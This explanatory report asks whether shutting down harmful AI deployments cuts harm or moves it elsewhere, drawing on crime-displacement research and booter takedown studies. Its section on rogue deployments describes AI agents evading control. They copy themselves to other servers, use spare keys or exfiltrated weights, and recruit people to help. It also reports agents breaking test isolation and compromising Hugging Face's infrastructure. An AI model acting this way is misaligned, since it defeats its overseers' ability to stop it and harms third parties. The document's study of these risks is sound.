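# Does shutting down a harmful AI deployment reduce harm or move it to another provider?

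## What a shutdown is and how harm can move afterwards

Shutting down an AI deployment means cutting off a running AI model, or someone's access to one, to stop harm. A deployment is a model that is running and available for use, together with the accounts, keys, servers and tools it needs. Companies close fraudsters' accounts, regulators can order a model off the market, and police seize servers. The harm may then end, shrink, or continue through another company.

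In an invented case, six people run a romance fraud. They use a chatbot from one model company to write affectionate messages in five languages, and they send 1,000 messages a day until the company notices and closes their account. The group can keep using AI in four ways. It can register again with the same company under a false name, or open an account with a rival. It can buy access from a relay, a service that passes customers' requests to a model they could not otherwise use, or could use only at a higher price. Or it can download a model and run it on a rented server, where no model company sees the messages. The group can also go back to writing by hand, or give up the fraud.

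Suppose the group, which sent 1,000 messages a day before the ban, settles for a weaker model elsewhere and sends 600. The ban has then prevented 400 messages a day, although the company that imposed it sees a fall from 1,000 to zero. The move also took money, time and skill, exposed the group to risk, and left it with lower quality. Together, these are the group's switching cost.

In a real case from August 2026, OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam campaign in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The scammers had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams. Blocking registrations makes it harder for them to return under a false name, but it doesn't stop them from using rival companies, relays or downloaded models.

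### The layers of a deployment

Few users run a large model on their own machines. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a hosted model into five layers: the model itself, the software that runs it on shared processors, the interface that identifies and bills callers, the application that assembles each prompt, and the output, including any actions that follow from it. On an ordinary public service, one company operates the first three layers. Someone else often builds the application and may buy access through resellers.

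An AI deployment usually depends on services from several firms. Each of these firms is a provider and can cut off its own service.

| Provider | What it can cut | What the cut leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | An account, a key or a whole model | The user's own programs, and other companies' models |
| Cloud host | A rented server | Copies of the program or model, which the user can start elsewhere |
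| Reseller or relay | A customer's access | The model, and every other way to reach it |
| Model-sharing site | A model's page and further downloads | Copies that people already hold |
| Payment firm | The means to pay or to collect money | Services already paid for, and other ways to pay |
| Owner of a tool, such as an e-mail service | The tool account | The model and the remaining tools |

A shutdown can be limited to a single project, resource or model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of the controls that AI companies document, lists permissions that Google's cloud service sets for single projects and resources, and a console where an administrator can revoke access to one model. Shutdowns are harder to target when customers use a relay. The developer typically sees the relay's account and not the customers behind it, so closing that account cuts off everyone who used it. Zhou and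 colleagues point out that customers also cannot verify which model a reseller is really serving them without some additional mechanism.

Model-sharing sites host finished applications as well as models. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) counts over 930,000 public AI applications on Hugging Face, the largest of the three sites it covers. Developers can start a new application by copying the source code of an existing one, so an application that Hugging Face removes may already have copies under other names.

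AI agents, systems in which a model plans tasks and carries them out with tools, add more places to intervene. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, their processors and the power supply. Different firms usually control them, and a halt at one can leave work running at another. The program may still carry out instructions it received before the model stopped answering, and it may replace a tool it loses with another. A halt at any of these places does not undo messages already sent or payments already made.

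### Kinds of shutdown

An account ban removes one customer and leaves the model running for everyone else. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a ban on a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. A ChatGPT ban does not take down the campaign's website, which was filled with copied and misattributed academic work.

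Revoking a key is narrower still, because the account can stay open. A key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to prove which account it belongs to. Once the company revokes it, every program that relies on it stops getting answers. This suits stolen keys, because the rightful owner only needs a new one. It also works on agents. Perez points out that an agent's program is conventional software, so revoking a credential or cutting a connection will stop it whatever text the model produces. But somebody has to control that credential and know that it needs revoking.

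A company can also withdraw a whole model. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored access in stages until July 1. According to Perez, the company objected to the order partly because other public models offered comparable capability. This is an argument from displacement, because if the objection was right, a determined misuser could have switched to another model and lost little capability.

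Companies also routinely retire old models, and how lawful users respond gives a rough idea of how people switch when they aren't hiding. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied open-source software projects that moved off retired models. Among moves away from Anthropic models, 89% came only after the retirement, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Moves jumped 25-fold after Anthropic retirements that came with a firm 60 days' notice. So even users with advance warning mostly waited until after the retirement, then moved quickly. However, the percentages cover only projects that moved and don't show how many gave up. Unlike an honest programmer, a fraud group also has reasons to prepare a second account.

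Removing a model's weights from a sharing site stops new downloads from that site but does not delete the copies people already have. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and an open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but none of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed is directed at the sites that distribute models.

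In a classic takedown, police, courts or hosting firms seize or disconnect servers, and the operator loses any data that was not backed up. Arrest is the only measure on this list that does not depend on which provider the offender uses, because a person in custody cannot open an account with a rival company. Colleagues who are still free can carry on, however, and so can newcomers. All of these measures are uncommon. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that no stop of any kind occurred in roughly four-fifths of them.

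### Forms of displacement

Criminologists have argued since the 1970s about what happens to crime when one opportunity closes. If the crime moves, they call it displacement. Barnes's *Defining and Optimizing Displacement* traces five forms of displacement (time, place, target, method and type of offence) to a 1976 article by Reppetto, and a sixth (new offenders) to Barr and Pease in 1990. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Electronic crime displacement* illustrates all six with computer crime, and they apply fairly easily to AI.

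| Form | In computer crime | In AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Offenders pick victims in countries with weaker network security or lighter penalties | The fraud group opens an account with a rival model company |
| Time | Offenders work during heavy traffic, which hides their transactions | The group waits a month, until checks on new accounts relax |
| Target | Offenders turn to small businesses with poor security | The group leaves a dating site that screens for AI-written messages and works one that does not |
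| Method | Offenders bribe or threaten staff for access | The group runs a downloaded model, or hires people to write |
| Type of offence | Offenders force people to withdraw cash | The group gives up romance fraud and makes fake nude images for blackmail |
| New offender | Others attack a target after the first offenders are gone | Police arrest the group, and another gang takes over its scripts and victims |

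The categories overlap online. A move from a hosted chatbot to a downloaded model changes the place and the method together.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* calls the sixth form replacement, and keeps the word displacement for changes that offenders make so that they can go on offending. That distinction is sensible for studying offenders, but a study of harm needs a wider meaning, because the victims of a romance fraud lose their money whether the same offender or a new one defrauds them. In this wider sense, displacement is harm that continues elsewhere, by other means or by other people, because one route closed.

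Barnes shows that displacement can look impossible, inevitable or anything in between, depending on how a researcher defines it. One study of burglars counted an offender as displaced only if a second attempt followed on the same day. At the other extreme, any later crime by the same person counts. Applied to a banned chatbot user, the one-day rule would miss someone who spent a week setting up a server, and the loose rule would count as displacement a fraud that the person would have committed anyway.

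Criminologists call displacement benign when the new offences are fewer or less serious, or fall on less vulnerable people, and malign when the move makes things worse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to AI can make things worse in this way, by pushing activity out of settings that outsiders can partly audit and into ones with minimal oversight. Its evidence comes largely from export controls and the smuggling of AI chips, which concern countries and large organisations, so it may not apply to a banned fraudster.

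The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, where harm also decreases in places the intervention did not cover. Clarke and Weisburd named the effect in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* and described two mechanisms. In deterrence, offenders overestimate their risk of arrest. A bus fleet in the north of England had live cameras on two of its 80 double-deck buses and dummies on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the fleet, apparently because children did not know which buses had cameras. In discouragement, offenders no longer think the reward is worth the effort, even if the risk of arrest has not changed. On one British housing estate, coin-fed gas and electricity meters were removed only from homes that had already been burgled. Burglary fell across the estate because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter full of cash.

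Banning one fraud group from an AI service could discourage others. They might hear of the ban and assume that every AI company watches as closely, or they might find that new accounts are closed too soon to be worth opening. The company's count of banned accounts would not measure this benefit or any displacement to other providers.

### Misuse and rogue deployments

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) separates AI risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. The deployments targeted by shutdowns can be divided similarly. A misused deployment is a model that a person uses to cause harm, while a rogue deployment consists of AI agents acting outside the control of the people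 responsible for them. So far, a person has been in charge of every harmful deployment.

When a misused deployment is shut down, the people misusing it decide whether to move to another provider. The fraud group can compare prices, wait, hire a programmer or lose interest. In a rogue deployment, the software might move itself by copying its program to another server or using a second key. It would need a machine to run on, a working credential and a model to call. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can still block the software's access to it wherever the program has moved, unless the software has copied the model's weights elsewhere.

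It can be hard to know whom to cut off. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test found a way to communicate and broke out onto the internet. Seven hundred of them compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. According to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems, but it couldn't control the models behind them.

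The two cases can mix. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help copy out its weights. That person could also supply the server and the money.

Open-weight models matter in both cases because the developer can't cut off access to a copy that someone has downloaded. A fraud group using a downloaded model has no model account to ban. A rogue agent built on such a model doesn't depend on the developer's servers, and nobody needs to steal the weights to make another copy. The agent still needs processors, electricity and usually a host, so a cloud company could act if it knew what its customer was running. Public models are plentiful. Hugging Face hosted more than two million by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, though many are presumably variants of one another.

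### Why older online cases serve as evidence

Little research tracks where banned AI users go next, but older kinds of online crackdown have been studied for longer. Police have closed booters (websites that sell attacks that flood a target with traffic) and broken up botnets (networks of hijacked computers controlled by one operator). Social platforms have removed whole communities (deplatforming). Investigators have pursued bulletproof hosts, which rent out servers and knowingly ignore or evade abuse complaints.

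These cases resemble AI shutdowns more closely than street crime does, because relocating online involves little physical distance. In *Crime displacement in digital drug markets*, Ladegaard notes that the authorities can wipe out an illegal website, but its owners can quickly rebuild it on new servers and addresses. Ladegaard measured MDMA sales in a large online market before and after the arrest of a leading seller to see whether trade then relocated.

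Shutting down an AI deployment differs from taking down a booter, botnet or forum in several ways. A booter exists to sell attacks, but a model company serves mostly lawful customers and cannot shut down its whole service to stop a few abusers. People who have downloaded a model still have it after the original page is removed, whereas a botnet operator who loses the network has to hijack computers again. Researchers can count flood attacks from traces in network traffic, but they can rarely tell which model wrote a fraudulent message. AI models also improve within months, so the substitute available after one ban may be much better than the one available after the previous ban. Finally, a group of rogue AI agents might be able to set itself up again without people, which a banned forum cannot do.

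## Theory and street-crime studies of when offenders move

Criminologists have two opposing views of what offenders do when someone blocks a crime. One is that certain people are disposed to offend and stay motivated whatever the police do, so they find another target. Critics of targeted policing have argued along these lines since at least Reppetto's 1976 article. The other, which Cornish and Clarke set out in 1987, is that offenders pick a particular crime because its reward seems worth the effort and risk. They often choose hastily and with poor information, but if the crime gets harder, many will decide that the next-best one isn't worth the trouble. Clarke and Weisburd built their idea of diffusion of benefits on this second view.

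Interviews with offenders give each view some support. In a 1984 study, Bennett and Wright asked burglars what they did when something prevented a burglary, and 43% said they would look for another opportunity. Some of the others took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. They may have tried again later, so the 43% is not a long-run rate.

### How much harm a shutdown removes

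Even if many offenders move, a shutdown can still do a lot of good. The amount depends on three quantities. Let H be the harm that the closed route caused before, s the share of the activity that continues by any other route, and q the harm that each continuing act does compared with before. The harm that continues is H × s × q, so:

harm removed = H(1 − s × q)

Suppose the victims of the romance fraud group in the invented case lost $1,000 a day before the ban. The group now sends 600 messages a day instead of 1,000, so s is 0.6. If the weaker model's messages are less convincing and each brings in half as much, q is 0.5. Victims then lose $300 a day, so the ban has reduced their losses by $700 a day. But if the group moves to a downloaded model that will also write blackmail threats, and each message does twice as much damage as before the ban, q is 2. Victims then lose $1,200 a day, so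 the ban has increased their losses by $200 a day.

The ban breaks even when s × q equals 1. If s is 0.6, the remaining messages would have to become about 67% more harmful before the ban did net damage. If s is 0.9, an 11% increase would be enough. So the more users get around a ban, the less their behaviour has to worsen afterwards for the ban to do net damage.

The value of s also depends on the period measured. A group that needs three months to rebuild and then returns to full strength has an s of 0.75 over one year and 0.95 over five. Someone who checks after a month would find no harm, and someone who checks only in the fourth month would find as much harm as before, so both would be wrong about the year as a whole.

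The share s can also exceed 1, for instance if newcomers rush in to replace the banned group, or if the agents in a rogue deployment multiply after a partial shutdown. The sum excludes any diffusion of benefits, which is an extra gain, and the loss to lawful customers, which can be large when a company withdraws a whole model.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Nobody can observe s directly on a city street. Researchers usually compare crime counts from several areas before and after an intervention, and the standard way to combine them comes from Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*. Their weighted displacement quotient needs counts from three areas. A is the area where the police acted, B is the area where crime would most likely go, and C is a control area that the intervention should not affect.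 With 0 for the period before and 1 for the period after, the quotient is:

(B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The numerator measures how crime in B changed relative to the control area, C, and the denominator does the same for A. Suppose crimes fall from 100 to 40 in A, rise from 50 to 70 in B, and stay at 500 in C. The numerator is 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04 and the denominator is 0.08 − 0.20 = −0.12, so the quotient is −0.33. A had 60 fewer crimes and B had 20 more, which means about a third of the drop in A was displaced to B, next door.

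If crime in A fell relative to the control, a negative quotient points to displacement and a positive one to diffusion of benefits. A quotient below −1 means that B gained more crime than A lost, so the intervention increased crime overall. Changing only the final count in B gives the following results.

| Crimes in B afterwards (50 before) | Quotient | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | B improved too, by a third as much as A |
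| 50 | 0 | No sign of movement either way |
| 70 | −0.33 | A third of the fall moved to B |
| 110 | −1 | The rise in B cancelled the fall in A |
| 130 | −1.33 | B gained more crime than A lost |

The control prevents a general trend from being blamed on the intervention. If crime had risen by 40% across the city, C would have gone from 500 to 700, and B's rise from 50 to 70 would only have kept pace, making the numerator zero. If the intervention fails and crime in A rises relative to the control, the denominator becomes positive and the quotient's sign means the opposite of what it means after a success. The quotient is therefore useful only when the intervention has succeeded.

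Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, applied the measure to five public housing sites in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C., during redevelopment. Cahill drew two concentric rings around each target area, each 1,000 feet wide. In Washington, the quotients consistently pointed to a diffusion of benefits across rings and periods. In Milwaukee, they were mixed, and some pointed to displacement. Cahill stresses that the results are descriptive, and that Bowers and Johnson designed the quotient to detect possible movement rather than to measure its absolute size. The "third" in the worked example is therefore best read as a rough indication.

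For an AI ban, A could be fraud on the company's own service. B is much harder to choose. A researcher who watches one rival company while the fraud group sets up a downloaded model will get a quotient near zero and may wrongly conclude that nothing moved. Counts of booter attacks partly avoid this problem because they can cover many sellers at once. The quotient also counts all incidents equally, so it can't show the rise in q that made the blackmail case worse than no ban.

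### What the street studies found

Most evidence on street crime suggests that displacement is not inevitable. In 2009 Guerette and Bowers reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, measures such as locks, lighting and cameras that make a crime harder or riskier to commit. They found 102 evaluations that allowed some check for whether crime had moved, with 574 checks in total. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion of benefits in 27%. In the 13 studies with enough data for a closer calculation, any displacement was on average smaller than the gain from the measures.

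The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* advises readers to treat these percentages as a general guide. Two reviewers recorded only whether each check contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, so a tiny shift counts as much as a large one. Some forms of displacement were also rarely studied. Only 5% of the checks looked for a change in the time of offending, and 36% of those found one. Another 14% looked for a change of target, and a third of those found one. Researchers most often checked for movement to another place, and 23% of those checks found it. The overall average is therefore weighted toward the form of displacement that researchers found least often, and a banned AI user is at least as likely to change method as place.

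There is even less research on changes of method. Bowers and colleagues studied burglary at houses after new gates closed off the alleys behind them. Burglars gradually began to break in at the front more often, a change that a short evaluation would have missed. Even so, burglary in the area fell substantially.

A second group of studies concerns hot-spot policing, in which police concentrate on the few small places where much of a city's crime occurs. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviews 65 studies containing 78 tests. In 27 of the studies, places were randomly assigned to extra policing. Sixty-two of the tests found noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. The average effect was small, and smaller still in the randomised trials. Where researchers measured effects on nearby areas, they more often found that the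 benefits had spread there than that crime had moved there.

However, the studies that measured displacement usually checked only the area very close to each hot spot. An evaluation in Peterborough, England, checked a 50-metre band around each one, and several American evaluations checked two blocks. These evaluations would have missed an offender who moved across town. Many of the studies, including a well-known patrol experiment in Minneapolis, did not measure displacement at all.

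Displacement is usually a side question in this research, but it was the main one in Weisburd and colleagues' *Does crime just move around the corner?* (2006), a study of two areas in Jersey City, New Jersey, one known for drug dealing and the other for prostitution. Police concentrated on both areas for six months, mostly with traditional enforcement. The researchers tracked events there over nine months, adjusted for citywide trends, and added interviews and fieldwork among the offenders. They concluded that crime in these markets did not simply move to nearby areas, which were more likely to benefit.

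Offenders interviewed in Jersey City said they stayed away from other areas partly because other offenders controlled them and working there would be dangerous. In London, women who had stopped selling sex after a crackdown around a park told Matthews that the obvious alternative was too far away to be worth it. The Jersey City study covers only two areas, both street markets where sellers depend on customers knowing where to find them. The researchers had planned to include a third area, known for burglary, but dropped it because the police did too little there, so the study doesn't cover thieves, who need no regular spot.

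### Bogotá and crimes committed for money

The best evidence on the other side comes from a 2016 experiment in Bogotá, Colombia (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019, *Place-based interventions at scale*). It covered 1,919 street segments, each a stretch of road between two intersections. For eight months, the police nearly doubled their time on 756 of the segments, from 92 minutes a day to 169. The city also improved lighting and cleaning on 201 segments. A random draw decided which segments received which treatment. The researchers looked for changes on almost 78,000 other streets within 250 metres.

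An earlier version of *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the two measures prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets. With the small increases on the many nearby streets included, its best estimate was that reported crime in the city rose by about 800, or 2%, though the range of uncertainty includes no change. These estimates imply about 900 extra crimes nearby for 100 prevented, a quotient of roughly −9, but a figure that extreme mostly reflects how unstable the ratio is when the direct effect is small. The finding that a large benefit is very unlikely is firmer. The published version puts the largest plausible fall in total crime at 2%.

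Over the eight months, property crimes rose by an estimated 990 and violent crimes fell by an estimated 177. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief kept from one street still has a reason to steal on another, whereas a fight prevented at one moment may never happen. They point to similar results from Mexico, where drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities after the authorities stepped up enforcement.

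Taken together, the earlier studies lean towards diffusion, but Blattman and colleagues think the results are still compatible with large harmful spillovers. The median hot-spot study had fewer than 30 places in each group, which is too few to detect a small increase spread over many surrounding streets. For example, one extra crime on each of 20 streets would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, yet it would cancel a fall of 20 crimes on the patrolled street.

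Enforcement can reduce harm even when determined offenders move. Blattman and colleagues cite a trial by Banerjee and colleagues in India in which drunk drivers avoided police checkpoints by taking other roads. Braga and colleagues report that the checkpoints still reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%.

The AI misuse that companies ban is often more like theft than like a fight. The romance fraud group works for money, every day, with scripts and a list of victims it has already invested in. The Bogotá study is therefore a better guide to its behaviour than the average of the street studies, and we should expect some displacement by default. By contrast, a teenager who impulsively tries to make a fake nude image of a classmate may well stop if the first tool refuses.

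### Switching costs for a banned AI user

Several things that keep street offenders in place are weak or absent online. Eck proposed in 1993 that offenders are less likely to take an opportunity the further it is from places they know. A rival chatbot is a few clicks away, and most people who misuse one chatbot have at least heard of another. People who switch chatbots also don't face a local gang that chases newcomers away. Street crime clusters at certain corners partly because few other corners have the same passing customers and hiding places, whereas several chatbots can do the same task, such as writing an affectionate message in Portuguese.

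Other obstacles to switching remain, and they vary with what the user wants to do. The most obvious is money. A downloaded model may be free, but the user still has to pay for a server with suitable processors, and stolen or resold access also has a price. Setting up the server takes skill, which a fraud group may have to hire. Buying access from a stranger requires trust, because the seller can take the payment and disappear, or keep a copy of everything the buyer sends. The model's quality matters far more for some tasks than for others. Romance messages only have to be competently written, so a fraud group may lose very little by using a weaker model. Someone who relies on a leading model to find flaws in software could lose most of what made AI useful.

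Some of these costs are mainly one-off, such as finding a seller or configuring a server, while a higher price or a worse model reduces the user's profit every day. Suppose the fraud group would earn $500 a week more with a substitute model than by writing by hand, after running costs, and that setup costs $2,000. Switching pays off only if the group can use the substitute for more than four weeks. If each provider closes the group's new accounts within two weeks, every attempt loses at least $1,000. But if the group can run a downloaded model on its own computer for a year, it gains $24,000. Repeated bans can therefore deter a group that a single ban would not, but only while someone can also find the group and cut it off when it uses the alternatives.

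Theory and street-crime studies suggest that offenders are more likely to move under three conditions. The most important is probably a lasting motive, usually money, and the best evidence for it comes from Bogotá. The second is familiarity with an alternative. For example, a group that already pays for two chatbots can replace one with the other the same day. The third is a substitute that works about as well for about the same price. Criminologists have mostly inferred these conditions from past results and have seldom set out to test them in advance.

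Offenders also have more opportunity to move when enforcement is brief or narrow. In a randomised trial included in Braga and colleagues' review, police in Kansas City, Missouri, raided crack houses on 98 blocks. Calls to the police and reported offences fell modestly, but the effect disappeared within two weeks. A single wave of account bans is more like those raids than like eight months of patrols.

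Displacement also depends on whether the organisers keep working. An experiment in violent hot spots in Philadelphia compared foot patrols, problem-solving and pursuing high-risk individuals. Only pursuing individuals had a significant effect, reducing violent crime by 42%, with signs of improvement in the surrounding blocks. But in a trial in Port St. Lucie, Florida, where detectives contacted repeat offenders, burglary and theft from vehicles did not fall significantly. Pursuing people rather than places blocks more of their options at once, but only if the pressure stops them from offending.

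## Before-and-after measurements of attack-service and botnet takedowns

When police close a booter and its customers move to a rival, their attacks still appear in worldwide counts of flood attacks. In AI, the closest equivalent is removing a relay or an image-abuse site rather than banning one account, because police close the service but leave most of its customers free to go elsewhere.

### How an interrupted time series works

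A takedown with worldwide effects leaves no untouched area to compare with. Researchers therefore compare the weeks after it with a forecast, a method called interrupted time series. They fit a model to a few years of weekly counts, with one term for the long-run trend and others for the time of year. They then add a term for the weeks after the takedown and test whether the counts in those weeks differ from what trend and season predict. In the booter studies, the model looks roughly like this:

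log(expected attacks in week t) = a + b × t + season + d × takedown

Here a is the starting level, b is the trend, d is the effect of the takedown, and "takedown" equals 1 in the affected weeks and 0 in all others. Because the equation uses logarithms, the percentage change is e^d − 1. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) estimated d at −0.393 for the FBI's December 2018 seizure of 15 booter domains (web addresses), which means about 32% fewer attacks than forecast.

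The method can't separate the effect of an intervention from the effects of other events around the same time. In October 2016, HackForums, then the largest hacking forum, closed its section for booters, and attacks fell. But in the preceding two months, police had arrested the alleged operators of two well-known booters, and a record-breaking attack had drawn worldwide attention. Researchers also have some freedom in choosing the affected weeks. Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks dropped well below the model's predictions and then matched them to known events, which tends to favour interventions that happened to precede a dip.

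The total number of attacks also doesn't show which customers moved to other booters. If attacks return to their old level after two months, every customer may have found another booter, or half may have given up and been replaced by newcomers. The takedown would have deterred people only in the second case.

### The booter seizures of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) and the Dutch police began the largest operation yet against booters. They seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. US authorities charged six people, and the NCA arrested an 18-year-old operator. In a second wave on 5 May 2023, the authorities seized 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, including nine whose domains they had also seized in December.

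Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) give the fullest evaluation in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Some of them had helped police prepare the operation by testing and ranking booters every week, so they had detailed records from before the seizures.

Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 returned, in a median of 19 hours. Most used nearly the same name with a different ending, such as .net in place of .com. Among the 23 that did not return, two operators openly gave up, offering their domains and source code for sale or looking for freelance programming work. All 11 booters seized in the second wave returned, in a median of 42 hours.

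The rise from 52% to 100% may be partly due to practice. Operators hit twice took a median of one hour to get a newly registered domain working the second time, compared with eight hours for the booters that returned after the first wave. But nine of the 11 had already come back once, and the less committed operators had left. Repeated bans on AI accounts would probably also filter out less committed users, so a rising return rate wouldn't prove that the bans were getting weaker.

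Some operators also changed providers. US companies had registered 43 of the 49 domains seized in December but only nine of the 13 seized in May. The numbers are small, but operators had good reason to leave US companies such as Namecheap and Cloudflare, which the FBI relied on to suspend and redirect the domains.

The booters that returned had trouble getting their customers back. Their new domains drew 80 to 90% fewer visits than the old ones had. Operators announced the new addresses on Telegram, but activity there fell over two months from about 1,000 messages a week to 300. A major directory of booters shut itself down after the first wave, and search engines soon showed mostly news and legal warnings. An operator could set up a new site in a few hours, but customers had to find it and, in many cases, open a new account.

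### How far attacks fell

Vu and colleagues used four sources of attack counts. Two were academic projects, Hopscotch and AmpPot, that run honeypots. These servers imitate the misconfigured machines, called reflectors, that booters exploit in reflected attacks. A booter sends a reflector small requests that appear to come from the victim, and the reflector sends much larger replies to the victim's address. The third source was alerts from customers of Netscout, a company that sells protection against flood attacks. The fourth was the running total of attacks that about three-quarters of booters display on their websites.

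The table gives approximate weekly counts of reflected and similar attacks, except in the last row, which counts attacks of all types. The last two columns show the study's estimates of d, converted to percentages.

| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the December 2022 seizures | Modelled change after the seizures | Modelled change at Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
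| AmpPot | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | +24%, not significant |
| Netscout | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −9%, not significant |

All four falls after the seizures were statistically significant. Vu and colleagues summarise them as a drop of 20 to 40% that lasted at most about six weeks. In the Hopscotch data, attacks then rose above their earlier level. The second wave had no clear effect in any of the four sources.

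It is hard to credit the police with the whole drop, because Hopscotch and Netscout recorded falls about as large at Christmas 2021, when there was no mass seizure. The data cover only two Christmases, too few to estimate the normal seasonal change reliably. Vu and colleagues still think the seizures mattered, because all four sources recorded significant falls in 2022 and only two did in 2021. But they treat the 2022 drop as an upper limit on the effect of the seizures, since it also includes any seasonal decline.

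Even at the top of the range, the effect over a year is small. Suppose booters launch 100 attacks a week, or 5,200 a year. A flat 40% fall for six weeks prevents 240 attacks, about 4.6% of the year's total, so s in the formula for harm removed is about 0.95 over the year. A 20% fall prevents 2.3%. If attacks recovered gradually within the six weeks, the reduction would be smaller. However, police chose Christmas because many people play online games then, so an attack prevented in those weeks may matter more than one prevented in March.

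### Where the customers went

Police redirected the seized domains to a notice hosted by Vu and colleagues, who logged the visitors. About a quarter of the 653,107 internet addresses that reached the notice visited more than one seized booter. So at least some customers knew of several sellers and tried another when the first was gone.

This is better evidence of movement than a total, but the researchers could follow visitors only between seized sites and the fake booters that the NCA had set up. They could not track customers who went straight to a surviving booter, which is a large gap. Internet addresses also don't match people exactly, since several people can share an address and one person can use several.

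Other data suggest that customers did not all move to the biggest surviving sites. Two booters that together accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks escaped both waves of seizures, and they grew no faster than before. The seizures did lasting damage to many individual booters, but the market recovered, mostly through smaller, newly established sites. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters or new methods of attack made up for the old sites' lost traffic.

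Booters also sell attack capacity to one another through programming interfaces, much as AI relays resell access to models. Requests to the seized booters through these interfaces fell by about 80% within a week. Months later, one access key was still being used to request three-hour attacks repeatedly, probably because a reseller's software had not detected that its supplier was offline. Such a reseller's customers would also lose service for a time, even if police did not know about them.

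### The 2018 seizures

Four years earlier, the FBI seized 15 domains, which took seven working booters offline. Collier and colleagues found that attacks stayed about 32% below forecast for ten weeks. Vu and colleagues cite that study but say attacks recovered in about six weeks.

The market also changed more than it did after 2022. Before the seizures, three large booters and many small ones shared the market. The FBI closed two of the large ones. The market eventually recovered, and the third large booter ended up with about 60% of it. Some smaller booters also gained customers, but a sudden influx could overwhelm them and stop their services from working. Attacks began to grow again in March 2019, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name.

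Collier and colleagues thought this concentration made the market more brittle, because a later takedown of the survivor could disrupt most of it at once. The same could happen in AI if bans pushed misusers towards a few large relays. Displacement would then make the next intervention easier, if someone could identify and close those relays.

In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) assessed the same operation less favourably. They examined traffic at an internet exchange, where networks connect to one another, and at two large internet providers. Requests to reflectors fell sharply after the seizures. At one provider, requests to time servers, a common type of reflector, dropped to 40% of their earlier level over 30 days. But neither the traffic that reached victims nor the number of systems under attack fell significantly.

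Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Kopp and colleagues compared the 30 or 40 days before the seizures with the same number of days afterwards, so they could not adjust for season. Their count of victims also left out attacks below one gigabit per second, of which there may have been many. However, they measured traffic on real networks, whereas honeypots record only the attacks that happen to use them. They argue that a seized website is only the front end of a booter, and that the reflectors behind it remain available to others. One seized booter had registered a spare domain six months in advance. Within three days of the seizure, the spare was among the million most popular websites, and customers' old passwords still worked on it.

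Collier and colleagues also estimated the effects of earlier events. Combining the size and length of the fall after each event gives a rough estimate of how much it reduced attacks over a year, again assuming that attacks would otherwise have stayed level. The 2022 row uses the top of the range from Vu and colleagues.

| Event | Fall | Duration | Share of a year's attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
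| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 7.5% |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 1.4% |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 1.2% |
| Sentencing of the makers of the Mirai botnet, and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 6.2% |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 6.2% |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 40% | 6 weeks | 4.6% |

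Closing HackForums to booter advertising had a greater measured effect than any seizure. Customers used the forum to compare booters and find new ones, so the closure affected many sellers at once. Some users moved to a replacement forum, which had almost 800 members when it closed in April 2018. The large effect measured for the Mirai sentencing is harder to believe, because Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect of court cases and other events may have disrupted the market in the same weeks.

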